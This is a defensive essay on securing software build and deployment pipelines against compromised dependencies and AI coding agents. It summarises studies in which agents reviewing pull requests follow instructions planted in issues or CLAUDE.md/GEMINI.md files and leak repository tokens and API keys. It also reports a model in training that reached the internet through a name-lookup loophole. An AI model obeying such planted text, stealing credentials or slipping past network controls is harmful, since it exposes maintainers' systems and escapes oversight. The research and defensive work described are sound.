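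Aqua Security gives two different reasons why one tag survived. One is GitHub's immutable releases feature, which is meant to prevent changes to a published release. The other is that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their changes. Aqua Security warns that GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious tags, and recommends using commit hashes.

The company found no indication that the attack had affected its commercial products. It builds them outside GitHub, with separate repositories, pipelines, secrets and signing systems, and adopts new open-source Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. The separate secrets would explain why the stolen tokens didn't work against the commercial products, and the delay would explain why the malicious code didn't reach them through an ordinary update. This evidence comes from the company and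 doesn't establish whether the attackers tried to compromise those products.

LiteLLM, the gateway between programs and language models, was one of the projects that used Trivy. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of its Python package, which were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, blame a compromised copy of Trivy in their pipeline. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version. All its steps, including the Trivy scan, shared one environment that held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, Docker and GitHub's container registry. Dholakia and Jaff do not say whether the steps ran as a single job.

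LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers apparently uploaded the packages straight to PyPI and that nobody had pushed malicious code to the main branch. Code review and branch rules could not have caught the attack, because the packages never passed through the repository. The exact route is uncertain. The notice also says the attackers may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, and Dholakia and Jaff present the scanner's role only as their current understanding.

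A scanner needs to read the code or image it inspects. If LiteLLM had given Trivy only that access, the malicious version could have copied mostly public material, and the attackers would have needed another way to get a PyPI credential. The company has since divided its pipeline into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. It stopped releases after the attack and published its first version through the new pipeline six days later, on 30 March.

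### Text in issues and pull requests

Packages, actions and scanners all bring code into the builder context, and an agent also brings in plain text. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) measured how often text from outsiders can influence what a workflow does. In some of these workflows, the text steers an agent that has tools. In others, it influences a model's answer, which an ordinary script then acts on.

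The program TaintAWI reads workflow files without running them. It traces the fields that outsiders control, such as an issue's title, into a model's prompt. Because those fields may influence the model's output, it also traces that output into later scripts and jobs. Finally, it discards any path blocked by an effective guard, such as a rule that only maintainers may start the agent. A prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard, because the model reads it together with the attack.

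The researchers collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, an outsider's text could flow to a sensitive operation, but guards blocked 362 of these. The program reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and confirmed 496, of which 343 were previously unknown. The text came from an issue in 86.5% of the confirmed cases.

In one example, a workflow in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, put the title and body of each new issue into a prompt and asked Codex to choose labels. The workflow let any GitHub user start the agent. A script in a separate job then read the answer and applied the labels. Despite this separation, an outsider could influence the script through the agent's answer, and could at least choose the labels. In a release workflow, where the answer might be a version number or the name of a server, the same design would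 let an outsider reach a deployment target indirectly. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the model's answer against a fixed list of permitted values before any script uses it.

They also advise passing the agent only the issue's number and having it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the text separate from the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads it, so the measure probably reduces the risk of injection without removing it.

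The 496 cases are 3.7% of the workflows in the study. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found 13 real flaws among 400 alerts that only other tools had raised. However, they confirmed the cases by reading the workflows, and they acknowledge that missing secrets or failed runs can make a flaw hard to exploit in practice. Maintainers had replied about 26 cases and accepted or fixed 24 of them.

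The word "agentic" in the title is also slightly too broad, because nearly four fifths of the confirmed cases used actions/ai-inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text but has no tools of its own. Its users wrote the scripts that acted on the text. Actions with and without tools leave protection mostly to the user. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions the researchers examined let a workflow restrict who may start them.

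An attacker could influence changes on GitHub, such as labels, comments and edits, in 78.8% of the confirmed cases, and could influence shell commands or other tools that the agent ran in 61.9%. Wang and colleagues did not count how many of the jobs held deployment credentials, so these figures don't show how often an attacker could have released anything. If an agent has a shell and a production key, a carefully worded issue may be enough to make it deploy. Without the key, the same issue can still lead it to mislabel reports, post misleading comments or damage files on its own machine.

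### Agent configuration files

Agents also take instructions from files in the repository. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, so a team can describe its conventions once. But when a workflow fetches a pull request for review, the agent loads the version of the file in that pull request, so an outsider can submit a change along with instructions for the agent reviewing it.

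Isbarov and colleagues tested this with GitInject, their framework for attacking live workflows. For each test, GitInject creates a temporary repository, installs a real workflow and submits the attack. It then waits for the workflow to finish and looks for evidence that the attack worked, such as a token in a public comment. The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of another coding agent, running each attack five times. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

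Where the malicious instructions were placed often mattered more than how they were worded. The researchers put the same instructions in a configuration file and in the description of a pull request. Seven of the nine models they compared followed the instructions in the configuration file. Each of these seven faced two attacks, making fourteen comparisons, and in ten of them the attack succeeded through the file but failed through the description. For example, none of the three Gemini models revealed the workflow's Gemini key when the instructions were in the description, but all three did when they were in GEMINI.md.

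Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted injections through both channels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study, resisted those in the descriptions but followed those in the configuration files in both attacks. A team therefore can't count on its next model to resist these injections.

To check whether the results depended on exact wording, the researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten ways each. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, every rewrite of the configuration file attack succeeded and every rewrite of the description attack failed. Two Claude Code attacks through configuration files also worked every time on GitLab, another hosting service, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On Hugging Face, asking for the job's token in the description also worked, although the same text had failed on the other two platforms.

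The successful attacks gave an outsider the job's repository token, the Gemini key, a list of the owner's private repositories, or a review that missed a planted flaw. Another attack made the agent do expensive work, costing $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7. None of the attacks obtained a deployment credential. However, Google's tool hides the Gemini key from the agent's own commands, and the agent still got it by reading the environment of the process that had started the agent. A similar command would have returned a production key if the job had held one in that environment.

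Three simulators, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them, missed most of the attacks that succeeded in live workflows. Across 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 attacks succeeded live. AgentDojo, the best simulator, missed 10 of the 14 (71%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. An imitation shell has no credentials on its disk, so an agent that obeys the attacker finds nothing to steal and the simulator records the attack as a failure. AgentDojo also predicted eight successes that GitHub's real restrictions prevented. The simulators were not designed to imitate a delivery pipeline, so these results are no reason to distrust them elsewhere, but a team that relied on them here would have greatly underestimated its risk.

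### Which defences worked

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks to measure how much each defence interfered with legitimate reviews.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not leave the repository token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
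| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Token, tools and Markdown defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| These three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The simplest defence is a one-line setting that stops GitHub's standard action for fetching code from saving the job's repository token to a file. The action normally saves the token so that later steps can use it. Turning this off stopped three attacks that stole the token from the file, and it didn't affect the legitimate tasks. The defence works whether or not the model follows the injected instructions, because the file no longer contains a token.

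Restricting the agent's tools removed the shell commands it needed to search for credentials, but one legitimate task also needed a shell. Removing Markdown files eliminated both the malicious configuration files and genuine documentation. Removing these files may not remain effective, because the Gemini CLI also loads commands from another type of file and vendors add new kinds of configuration with each release. The researchers did not test these other sources of instructions.

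Two attacks still succeeded against the three defences combined: a pull-request description that led the reviewer to overlook a flaw, and the attack that ran up the bill. The author filter stopped both by blocking reviews of outsiders' work. All nine attacks came from outsiders, so the filter's perfect score follows from the choice of attacks. It would not stop a malicious configuration file that someone had already merged. A maintainer could instead approve each run before it starts, but approving a malicious request would leave the agent as exposed as before.

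Five runs are too few to measure an attack's success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, an attack that failed in all five could still have a success rate of up to 43%, and one that succeeded in all five could have a rate as low as 57%. Each model faced only two configuration-file attacks, which the researchers consider too few to show a trend. They also changed the trigger of Google's workflow from its default, which let the workflow use secrets when reviewing outsiders' requests and made the theft of the Gemini key possible. Google documents this option with a security warning. The researchers reported the flaws to the providers before publication, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

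GitInject did not test a full split between a builder and a deployer context. The nearest defence in the table lets the agent advise but not merge, which prevents it from putting a bad change into the main branch by itself. All nine attacks still succeeded against this defence, because GitInject counted an attack as successful if it leaked a credential, ran up a bill or spoiled a review. Removing the power to merge doesn't prevent any of these. To measure what separation adds, a study would have to place a deployment credential in one context, attack an agent in the other, and check whether anything changed on the target.

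## The deployer context and its own credentials

Production credentials belong in the deployer context, which installs the finished software, rather than in the builder context. Creating a deployer context takes more than moving the deploy step to a second machine. The team also has to decide which identity the deployer acts under, what that identity may change, who may start the deployer, and who may edit its instructions.

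The online shop's deployer runs as a job in the "production" environment. It is allowed to replace the running copies of the shop with a new image, make an approved change to the database's structure, and publish a new version of the npm package. Two maintainers are allowed to start it, and only they are allowed to edit its workflow file.

Letting every developer edit the workflow file can make the other precautions useless, because an agent using a developer's account can add a command and wait for a maintainer to start the next deployment. The deployer's role shouldn't be able to create access keys or register new trusted identities, which is how the attacker in the November campaign kept access to victims' cloud accounts. A credential for trial releases shouldn't be able to publish real ones, a separation that Cline lacked.

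### Why the deployer should do very little

GitHub's guidance on securing workflows describes pipeline tools as offering "remote code execution as a service". Any code that a job runs can use the job's credentials, so a deployer should run as little code as possible. Builds run a lot of code, because the package manager downloads third-party code and the tests run whatever developers and agents have written. LiteLLM took a similar risk when it ran a security scanner where its publishing credentials were available.

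The shop's deployer therefore fetches a finished image from the build registry by its digest, checks it, and tells the cloud provider to run it. The deployer doesn't run scripts from the shop's repository, install packages or compile anything. If the image needs a correction, the builder has to make a new one.

Some code from the repository, such as a database migration, is hard to keep out of the deployer context because it needs authority over the database. A migration is a script that adapts the database to a new version of the program. The shop can put the script in the image and run it in a separate process with a credential for the database alone. A harmful migration could still destroy customer data, but it couldn't replace the servers or publish the npm package.

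The deployer also needs tools, such as the action that signs in to the cloud. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) made lockfiles for workflows generally available. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions call. But the lockfile is in the same folder as the workflow files, so anyone who can edit that folder without review can choose a different commit.

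### How a job obtains a temporary credential

The deployer can exchange an identity token for temporary access to the cloud, so it doesn't have to store a cloud key. This is called identity federation. An administrator controls the exchange with a trust rule, which specifies what a token must contain before the cloud provider grants a role.

The workflow file must first give the job the `id-token: write` permission, as ScrambleID's *GitHub Actions OIDC Federation Across Clouds* explains. Any step in the job can then request a token. GitHub fills in the claims, which are facts about the run, and signs them, so changing a claim would invalidate the signature. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than 20 claims, including the event that triggered the run and the type of runner. The cloud provider verifies the signature and the expiry time, then compares the claims with the trust rule.

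GitHub signs tokens for all its customers, so a valid signature proves only that a job ran on GitHub. The trust rule has to pick out the right job. It usually checks the audience, which names the service that should accept the token, and the subject, a line of text describing the job.

The subject is much better evidence of where a job comes from than the audience, because GitHub composes the subject itself. GitHub's reference suggests using the audience to restrict a role to one organisation, since it defaults to the web address of the repository's owner. But the reference also explains that a job can request a different audience, so an outsider's job could presumably request the shop's.

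### Two trust rules compared

Suppose the shop's organisation is called corner-shop, its repository is called storefront, and their permanent ID numbers on GitHub are 1234 and 5678. An administrator could write either of these rules, where the star stands for any text:

- Wide rule: `repo:corner-shop@1234/storefront@5678:*`
- Narrow rule: `repo:corner-shop@1234/storefront@5678:environment:production`

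The table shows which jobs each rule accepts, assuming that all of them have permission to request a token.

| Job | End of its subject | Wide rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys from the main branch and names the environment "production" | `environment:production` | Access | Access |
| Tests the main branch | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Access | Refused |
| Builds from the tag "v2.1" | `ref:refs/tags/v2.1` | Access | Refused |
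| Runs after a push to the agent's branch | `ref:refs/heads/fix-shipping` | Access | Refused |
| Reviews a pull request | `pull_request` | Access | Refused |
| Runs on the agent's branch, from a workflow file edited to name "production" | `environment:production` | Access | Access, unless the environment's own rules stop the job |

The wide rule gives the production role to the test job, and so to every package the tests load. The narrow rule refuses that job but accepts the edited workflow. When a job names an environment, GitHub puts the environment in the subject in place of the branch, so the cloud provider can't tell from the subject that the job came from the agent's branch. GitHub therefore has to stop that job before it starts, using protection rules on the environment. Without those rules, any workflow file can use the environment.

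The ID numbers in these rules are new. Subjects used to contain only names, so if an organisation gave up its name, a new owner could take it and obtain tokens with the same subject (GitHub, 2026). Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use the new format automatically. Others keep the old format unless their owners opt in.

GitHub's first version of the format joined the name and the number with a hyphen, which names can also contain. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes how an attacker could exploit this by registering an organisation called "corner-shop-1234" and waiting for the real corner-shop to adopt the new format. The two organisations could then produce identical subjects. GitHub disabled the feature and later replaced the hyphen with the @ sign, which no user or repository name can contain.

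A team that switches formats must also update its trust rules, or the cloud will refuse its deployments. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* warns the ministry's teams that each repository they switch needs a matching change in Azure. Since January 2026, Amazon's cloud has been able to check the repository's permanent number as a separate claim, so a team can avoid this work there.

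### Why a short lifetime is not enough

Short-lived credentials don't protect a job from code already running inside it. Suppose the shop builds and deploys in a single job, and one of its dependencies is malicious. Even without finding a key, the package can request an identity token just as the deploy step would, exchange it for the production role's credentials and replace the shop's image within seconds.

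The permission belongs to the job and every step can use it, so putting the request in the last step wouldn't help. Attackers can also take a token from the runner's memory, as they did at TanStack. Granting the permission to all of a workflow's jobs is convenient, but the test job then gets it too.

If the shop builds and deploys in separate jobs, the malicious package runs in a job that doesn't belong to the production environment. Even if that job can request a token, the token's subject doesn't match the narrow rule, so the cloud provider refuses it. This protection comes from the two jobs having different identities and doesn't depend on how long the tokens last.

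### Editing the deployment workflow itself

An attacker who can't get into the deployer's job may be able to rewrite it. Security researchers call this direct poisoned pipeline execution. It is possible because, as GitHub (2026) explained in June, a workflow normally runs from the file in the commit that triggered it, and by default anyone with write access can trigger one. An attack on the shop could go like this:

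1. The attacker uses a developer's stolen credential to create a branch.
2. On that branch, the attacker edits the deployment workflow so that it starts on every push, and adds a command of their own.
3. The attacker pushes the branch. GitHub runs the edited file with whatever secrets and identity it can obtain.

The attack works without a merge or review, and an agent whose token can edit workflow files could also carry it out. In the indirect version, the attacker edits a file that the workflow reads, such as a build script, instead of the workflow itself.

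In May 2026, the attackers in the Megalodon campaign mostly used compromised credentials to modify workflows directly. Researchers at SafeDep counted 5,718 malicious commits in 5,561 public repositories within about six hours, according to a report on longform.social.

Two months later, GitHub (2026) began holding workflow runs it flags as potentially malicious until somebody with write access approves them in a logged-in web session. An attacker therefore can't approve a run with a stolen access token, but might be able to with a stolen browser session. The protection covers only public repositories. GitHub also doesn't explain how it recognises a malicious run, so a team shouldn't rely on the protection to catch a small, careful edit.

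Outsiders without write access have also been able to obtain a repository's secrets through pull requests from forks. Such a pull request normally gets a read-only token and no secrets. Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub added a trigger called pull_request_target in 2020 so that workflows could label and comment on these requests. The trigger runs the original repository's workflow with access to its secrets. In 2021, GitHub's own security researchers described how a workflow that also fetches and runs the fork's code exposes those secrets to the outsider. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the trigger from that date, a month later than first planned, unless a policy allows it. The change does not affect private repositories.

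### Protected branches and environments

A branch rule can require a review before anyone changes the main branch. That protects the accepted copy of the deployment workflow, but the attack on the shop runs from a new branch, which the rule doesn't cover. Workflows could also once approve pull requests, and Houwing notes that this satisfied a rule requiring approval. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but still allowed workflow approvals by default, so a team should check its own setting.

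The shop also has to prevent jobs on branches other than main from using its production credentials. A protected environment does this by accepting only jobs from main and holding each one until a named reviewer approves it. If the attacker's edited workflow names the production environment, GitHub rejects the job because of its branch. If the workflow leaves the environment out, the job runs, but the cloud refuses its token under the narrow rule. Any production secrets also have to be stored in the environment, because a job on any branch can read a secret stored for the whole repository.

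GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes a correction to how GitHub applies the branch rule. GitHub now checks the reference that the job runs from. It previously checked the pull request's source branch, whose name is chosen by the person opening the request. However, a job started by pull_request_target counts as running from the default branch, so it passes a rule that admits only main. If such a workflow names the production environment and runs code from a fork, the reviewer is the only remaining safeguard against an outsider reaching production.

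A required reviewer is useful only if the agent can't act as that reviewer. An agent that works through a maintainer's account may be able to approve its own deployment, because GitHub checks only the account. Who can change the environment's rules matters just as much. GitHub (2025) introduced custom roles with separate permissions for managing environments, secrets and runners, so a team can give these permissions to a release manager and withhold them from the account its agent uses.

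For a small team, a protected main branch and a protected environment with one reviewer probably give the most protection for the least work. They require only a few workflow changes and no new repository, but someone has to be available to approve each deployment.

### Keeping the deployment workflow in another repository

If many people and agents have write access to the shop's main repository, the maintainers can move the deployment instructions out of it. One way is to put them in a reusable workflow, which other workflows can call, and keep it in a separate repository that only the maintainers can change. The main repository's workflow can call the reusable workflow but can't add steps to its job.

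GitHub records the reusable workflow's path and branch in the identity token, and an administrator can add this claim to the subject. The cloud's trust rule can then require that the call comes from storefront, that the job belongs to the production environment, and that its steps come from the approved file on the main branch of the separate repository. A rule that checks only the workflow's path would be weaker, because another repository that can call the workflow might also obtain the role.

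The calling workflow still sets the values it passes, such as which image to install. An agent that can edit that workflow could make the approved workflow install the wrong image, so the deployer has to check those values.

The shop could instead move the whole deployer into the second repository and configure the cloud to trust only that repository. Maintainers would start deployments there, and the storefront repository would have no deployment identity. This separation is cleaner, but some changes would need two pull requests, one for the program and one for its deployment. The team would also have to protect a second repository, where a single stolen maintainer account could do a lot of damage.

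### Who may start a deployment

GitHub has also begun to separate write access from the right to run workflows. Its workflow execution protections let administrators list which people, roles and apps may start workflows, and which events may trigger them. The list can include or exclude Copilot, GitHub's coding agent.

The feature became generally available on 17 September 2026. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the release added rules for individual workflow files. The shop can now let an agent's account start the test workflow but not the deployment workflow. It can test the rules in evaluate mode, which shows what they would block without blocking it, although GitHub's documentation lists this mode only for its Enterprise Cloud plan.

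GitHub overstates the protections when it says in its announcement that they "close" the gap left by editable workflow files. The rules check who started a run and which event triggered it, not what the file contains. An attacker who steals a permitted maintainer's account can still edit the workflow and run it. A rule that covers only the shop's existing deployment file wouldn't apply to a new file with a different name that requests the same credentials. The rules also can't distinguish a developer from an agent using the developer's account. They work well as an addition to a protected environment but don't replace one.

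### Scoped secrets

A team can also guard against an edited workflow by withholding secrets from it. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub proposed scoped secrets, which a team could tie to a branch, an environment, a specific workflow file or a trusted reusable workflow. A modified or unexpected workflow would then receive no secrets. GitHub also promised that write access to a repository would no longer include the right to manage its secrets.

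GitHub aimed to make both changes generally available within about six months. Workflow execution protections met the same target, and lockfiles missed theirs by about a month. Neither scoped secrets nor the new limit on who can manage secrets appears in the July review of what GitHub had shipped or in its later Actions announcements, so both seem to be late. The custom roles from 2025 let an organisation grant the right to manage secrets separately, but they don't remove it from people who already have it through write access.

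Teams can already get much of the same protection for cloud credentials, because a cloud trust rule can require a particular reusable workflow. They can't do this for a service that accepts only a password or a fixed key. Such a secret is best stored in a protected environment, which limits which branches can use it but not which workflow files on those branches can.

### Publishing to npm with a person in the way

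The shop's npm package has a different deployment target, a public registry run by another company. With trusted publishing, npm checks the identity token, as the cloud provider does for cloud deployments, and accepts it if it matches the repository, workflow and environment named in the package's settings. Malicious code inside the matching job can still publish.

With staged publishing, a maintainer must use a second factor to approve each version that job uploads before it becomes public. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, the maintainer can download the package to inspect it first, and can approve it on npm's website or from the command line. Uploading needs no second factor, and InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) adds that it works with any type of token, so a pipeline can still run unattended. Someone who steals the pipeline's token can upload versions for approval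 but can't approve them.

This protection fails if the same pipeline can also publish directly. A team can restrict trusted publishing to the queue. GitHub recommends this combination because npm then rejects any attempt by that workflow to publish without approval.

GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that a package can have several trusted publishing configurations, such as one for trial versions and one for stable versions. An identity token has to match only one of them, so a single forgotten configuration that allows direct publishing bypasses all the stricter ones. Each configuration describes the job but not the version it publishes, so a workflow for trial versions could presumably also release a stable one. New configurations allow only staging unless the maintainer opts in to direct publishing, which makes this mistake less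 likely.

Setting this up is quick for most projects. Private DevOps' *Adopting npm stage publish in CI* estimates that a simple repository needs two changed lines, while a repository with many packages needs a small project. Approvals take continuing work. If the shop publishes its catalogue package once a month and a maintainer spends five minutes checking each version, this takes an hour a year. At the same rate, a team that releases 20 packages every working day would spend 100 minutes a day on checks, and would probably stop doing them.

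npm is gradually introducing batches to make this easier, with one second-factor challenge for up to 100 versions of different packages. Batches save time on the approvals but not on the inspection, and a maintainer who approves 100 packages together is unlikely to have opened many of them.

Approvals also cause delay. If the only maintainer is asleep or on holiday, an urgent security fix has to wait. Several approvers in different time zones shorten the wait, but each is another person an attacker can try to deceive. npm also disables the approval button until its malware scan has finished.

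Staged publishing is most useful against releases that nobody planned. The ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen would have waited in a queue for a maintainer who had no reason to expect them and might have wondered why there were ten, even without opening a package. Staged publishing is much less useful when a compromised build job adds malicious code to a release the maintainer is expecting. The name and version look right, so the maintainer has to inspect the package's contents or compare them with an independent build to notice anything wrong.

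For a library that outsiders install, preventing unplanned releases is worth an hour a year, so the shop should require approval for its catalogue package. The case is weaker for a company's internal packages that change many times a day, since people soon start to approve such frequent releases without checking them, and a bad version reaches fewer people.

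## Separate networks for building and deploying

Separate networks limit the damage if the online shop accidentally leaves a production key in its builder context, for example a database password in an old test configuration. If the builder has no route to the shop's targets, an agent that finds the password can't use it. If the builder also has limited egress, meaning it can open outbound connections only to a short list of addresses, a malicious package will have trouble sending the password to the package's author.

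A team can keep a runner out of the production network without blocking its internet access, or do the reverse. In the first case, an agent on the runner can leak the password, although it can't use it from there. If the runner is instead inside the production network with no internet access, the agent can't leak the password but can still delete the customer tables.

Some deployment targets, such as the cloud provider's management API, have public addresses, so only egress rules can block the builder's route to them. The npm registry is harder to block because npm downloads packages from the same host it publishes them to. If the shop lets its build job reach that host to install dependencies, the job can also reach a deployment target. The shop's package mirror avoids this, provided it only fetches packages and can't forward publish requests.

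### Routes nobody intended

A cloud machine can usually query a metadata service for facts about itself, such as its location. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, every virtual machine can reach this service by default, and the service also issues credentials for the machine's role, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking*. If an organization hosts its own runners on AWS and gives them a role that can deploy, any job can get a production credential with a few web requests, even though no secret appears in the workflow file.

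The surest remedy is to give the runner's role no permissions on any deployment target. A team can also keep containers from using the instance metadata service. The newer version of the service requires a token, and a hop limit sets how many network hops the response carrying that token can travel. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* gives a range of 1 to 64. A container on its own virtual network is one hop further away than the machine, so a limit of 1 stops the token from reaching it. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends requiring the token and setting this limit.

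AWS warns that a limit of 1 can cause problems for containers, and the limit doesn't protect every set-up. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) describes a "host" mode in which containers use the machine's own network interface. These containers are no further from the service than the machine itself, so the limit presumably has no effect on them. It also doesn't restrict jobs that run directly on the machine, so for those the team has to switch the service off or block its address.

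Companies often choose a shared private network for convenience. GitHub (2024) began letting customers place GitHub-hosted runners inside their own private network on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The customer's firewall rules then apply to the runners, which helps limit outbound traffic. But workflows can then also reach databases in that network and, through existing private connections, systems in the company's own buildings. The shop would need to put its builder's runners in a separate part of the network and block connections from there to production.

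A job that builds container images may use Docker, a program that runs containers, through a control socket, a special file on the runner. Docker normally has administrator rights, so a process that can write to this socket can start a container with access to the machine's entire disk. It can also give that container host networking, which defeats the hop limit. The team should keep the socket out of any container where an agent or a test runs, and build images with a tool that doesn't need it or on a machine that holds nothing else. The optional network proxy for the local sandbox in OpenAI's Codex similarly blocks connections to sockets of this type until the user lists them, according to *Agent approvals & security*.

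The builder can get around a firewall rule through an internal proxy, a server that makes web requests on behalf of other machines. If the builder can connect to the company's general proxy, it can reach whatever the proxy can reach, which may include administration pages for production. The builder needs its own proxy that refuses private addresses. Codex's proxy refuses them by default, even when a permitted domain name resolves to one. However, the owner of a domain can give a public address when the proxy checks the name and a private one when it connects. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and recommends that teams expecting hostile name servers add controls at a lower network layer.

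A machine that can't open a web connection can still send data out through name lookups. To find the address of a website, the machine sends the name to a resolver, which forwards it to a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can make malware look up a name that contains part of a stolen key, then read that part in the server's log. The attacker can also send instructions back in the server's answers. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), a model in training reached the internet through a loophole in this system.

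To prevent data theft through name lookups, the team can give the builder a resolver that answers only for permitted names, and block all other resolvers. The team also needs to keep the rules where the builder can't edit them. StepSecurity, which sells protection for runners, shows its default network policy blocking this kind of theft. But a list of permitted addresses in a workflow file overrides that policy, so an agent that can edit the file could presumably add an address of its own.

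### Push and pull deployment

The shop's deployer uses push deployment, in which the pipeline connects to the target and sends it instructions on what to run. In pull deployment, a process beside the target regularly fetches a description of what should be running and applies it. OpenGitOps, a project that publishes standards for this approach, has four principles: teams declare the state they want, they store it with a complete history that nobody can alter, software pulls it automatically, and the software keeps correcting the running system to match the declared state.

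Argo CD and Flux are tools that do this for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on a cluster of machines. If the shop moved its servers to Kubernetes and used Argo CD, a release would go like this:

1. The build job uploads a new image to the build registry.
2. A commit to a configuration repository changes the manifest, the file that names the image to run.
3. Argo CD, running inside the cluster, notices the commit. By default, it checks the repository about every three minutes.
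4. Argo CD compares the manifest with what is running and replaces the old image.

The pipeline no longer has to connect to the cluster:

| | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's credential for the cluster | Required | None |
| Inbound route from the pipeline to the cluster | Required | None |
| Cluster's credential for the configuration repository | None | Read only |
| What causes a deployment | A command from the pipeline | A commit to the configuration repository |

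These benefits depend on how the team sets up Argo CD. Argo CD's *Automation from CI Pipelines* describes an optional step in which the pipeline triggers an immediate deployment. The team loses the benefits if it uses this step, because the pipeline then needs a route to Argo CD and a token, or in one mode the cluster's own credentials. Automatic synchronisation makes the step unnecessary, and the repository host can still notify Argo CD of a new commit to avoid the three-minute wait. Argo CD's *Security* describes these notifications as untrusted, and they can only make Argo CD check the repository sooner.

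If the configuration repository is private, the cluster needs its own credential to read it, according to Flux Operator's *Flux Cluster Sync Configuration*. If that credential is read-only, someone who steals it could copy the shop's configuration but not change it.

Companies with many clusters often manage them all from one central copy of Argo CD. This copy stores the credentials for every cluster, and each cluster has to accept connections from it. Red Hat's *argocd agent architecture* describes an alternative in which each cluster deploys only to itself. A small program in each cluster connects outwards to the centre, which needs neither the clusters' credentials nor access to their APIs. argocd-agent's *Multi-cluster agent for Argo CD* describes the core design as stable but the project as not yet feature complete.

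### Why a commit becomes a deployment

Under pull deployment, anyone who can write to the watched repository can deploy. In Argo CD's own example, the pipeline commits the new image name directly to the configuration repository. If the shop copied that example, its build job would lose its key and direct access to the cluster, but it could still put any image into production within minutes by committing to that repository, with no check on the change.

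According to Argo CD's documentation, an attacker with access to a trusted repository could deploy malicious images, or delete entries so that the tool removes the corresponding parts of the live system. Automatic synchronisation doesn't delete anything unless the team turns deletion on, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*. But an attacker could still do much the same damage by replacing the shop's image with one that doesn't work.

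The shop should therefore let its build job propose a change to the configuration repository and have a maintainer merge it. Argo CD's documentation strongly recommends keeping configuration separate from source code, and Octopus Deploy's *Argo CD in Octopus* explains that this limits who can push to production. The maintainer also has to check for references to other repositories, because Argo CD checks only the first repository it fetches against its list of permitted repositories, and the tools that prepare manifests can then load files from repositories that aren't on the list.

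Write access to the build registry can also be enough to deploy. Flux Operator's documentation describes a "Gitless" arrangement in which Flux deploys directly from a container registry. If the shop's build job could write to the place Flux watches, uploading there would trigger a deployment. Even with a configuration repository, the manifest should name its image by digest so that nobody can change what the cluster fetches by moving a tag, and the deployer still has to check what it accepts.

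Pull tools also have broad permissions inside the cluster. By default, Argo CD has nearly full administrator rights. According to its *Security Documentation*, Flux gives the full administrator role to the two components that apply changes, but a team can make them act through a weaker account for each group of users. The shop could use such an account for its storefront to prevent a bad manifest from changing anything else in the cluster.

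The builder must not be able to reach the pull tool over the network either. ControlPlane's *Internal ≠ Isolated (Or Secure)* describes a flaw in Argo CD that the security firm Synacktiv reported to the maintainers in January 2025 and published on 1 July 2026. The component that prepares manifests doesn't check who is calling it, so anyone who can connect to it can run commands there and then make Argo CD deploy a program of their choice. If the shop ran its build jobs in the same cluster, a malicious dependency might be able to do this without first stealing a credential.

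No fix existed when ControlPlane wrote about the attack, but network rules that admit only Argo CD's own components would block it. The plain installation includes these rules, while the packaged version that most production users install leaves them off. The rules work only if the cluster's networking software enforces them.

Pull deployment is worth adopting for a team that already uses Kubernetes and can protect its configuration repository. Moving to Kubernetes just for this would be excessive, because a push deployer with its own runner and a protected environment also keeps the key away from the agent. The move also wouldn't help with the shop's catalogue package, since npm doesn't fetch new versions from a repository.

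### What an allowlist lets through

A builder needs some connections, so the team has to write an allowlist of permitted destinations. Codex's cloud service offers a ready-made one for common dependencies, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists its roughly 70 domains, including github.com, npmjs.org, pypi.org and docker.io. A build may well need these sites, but people can also publish on them.

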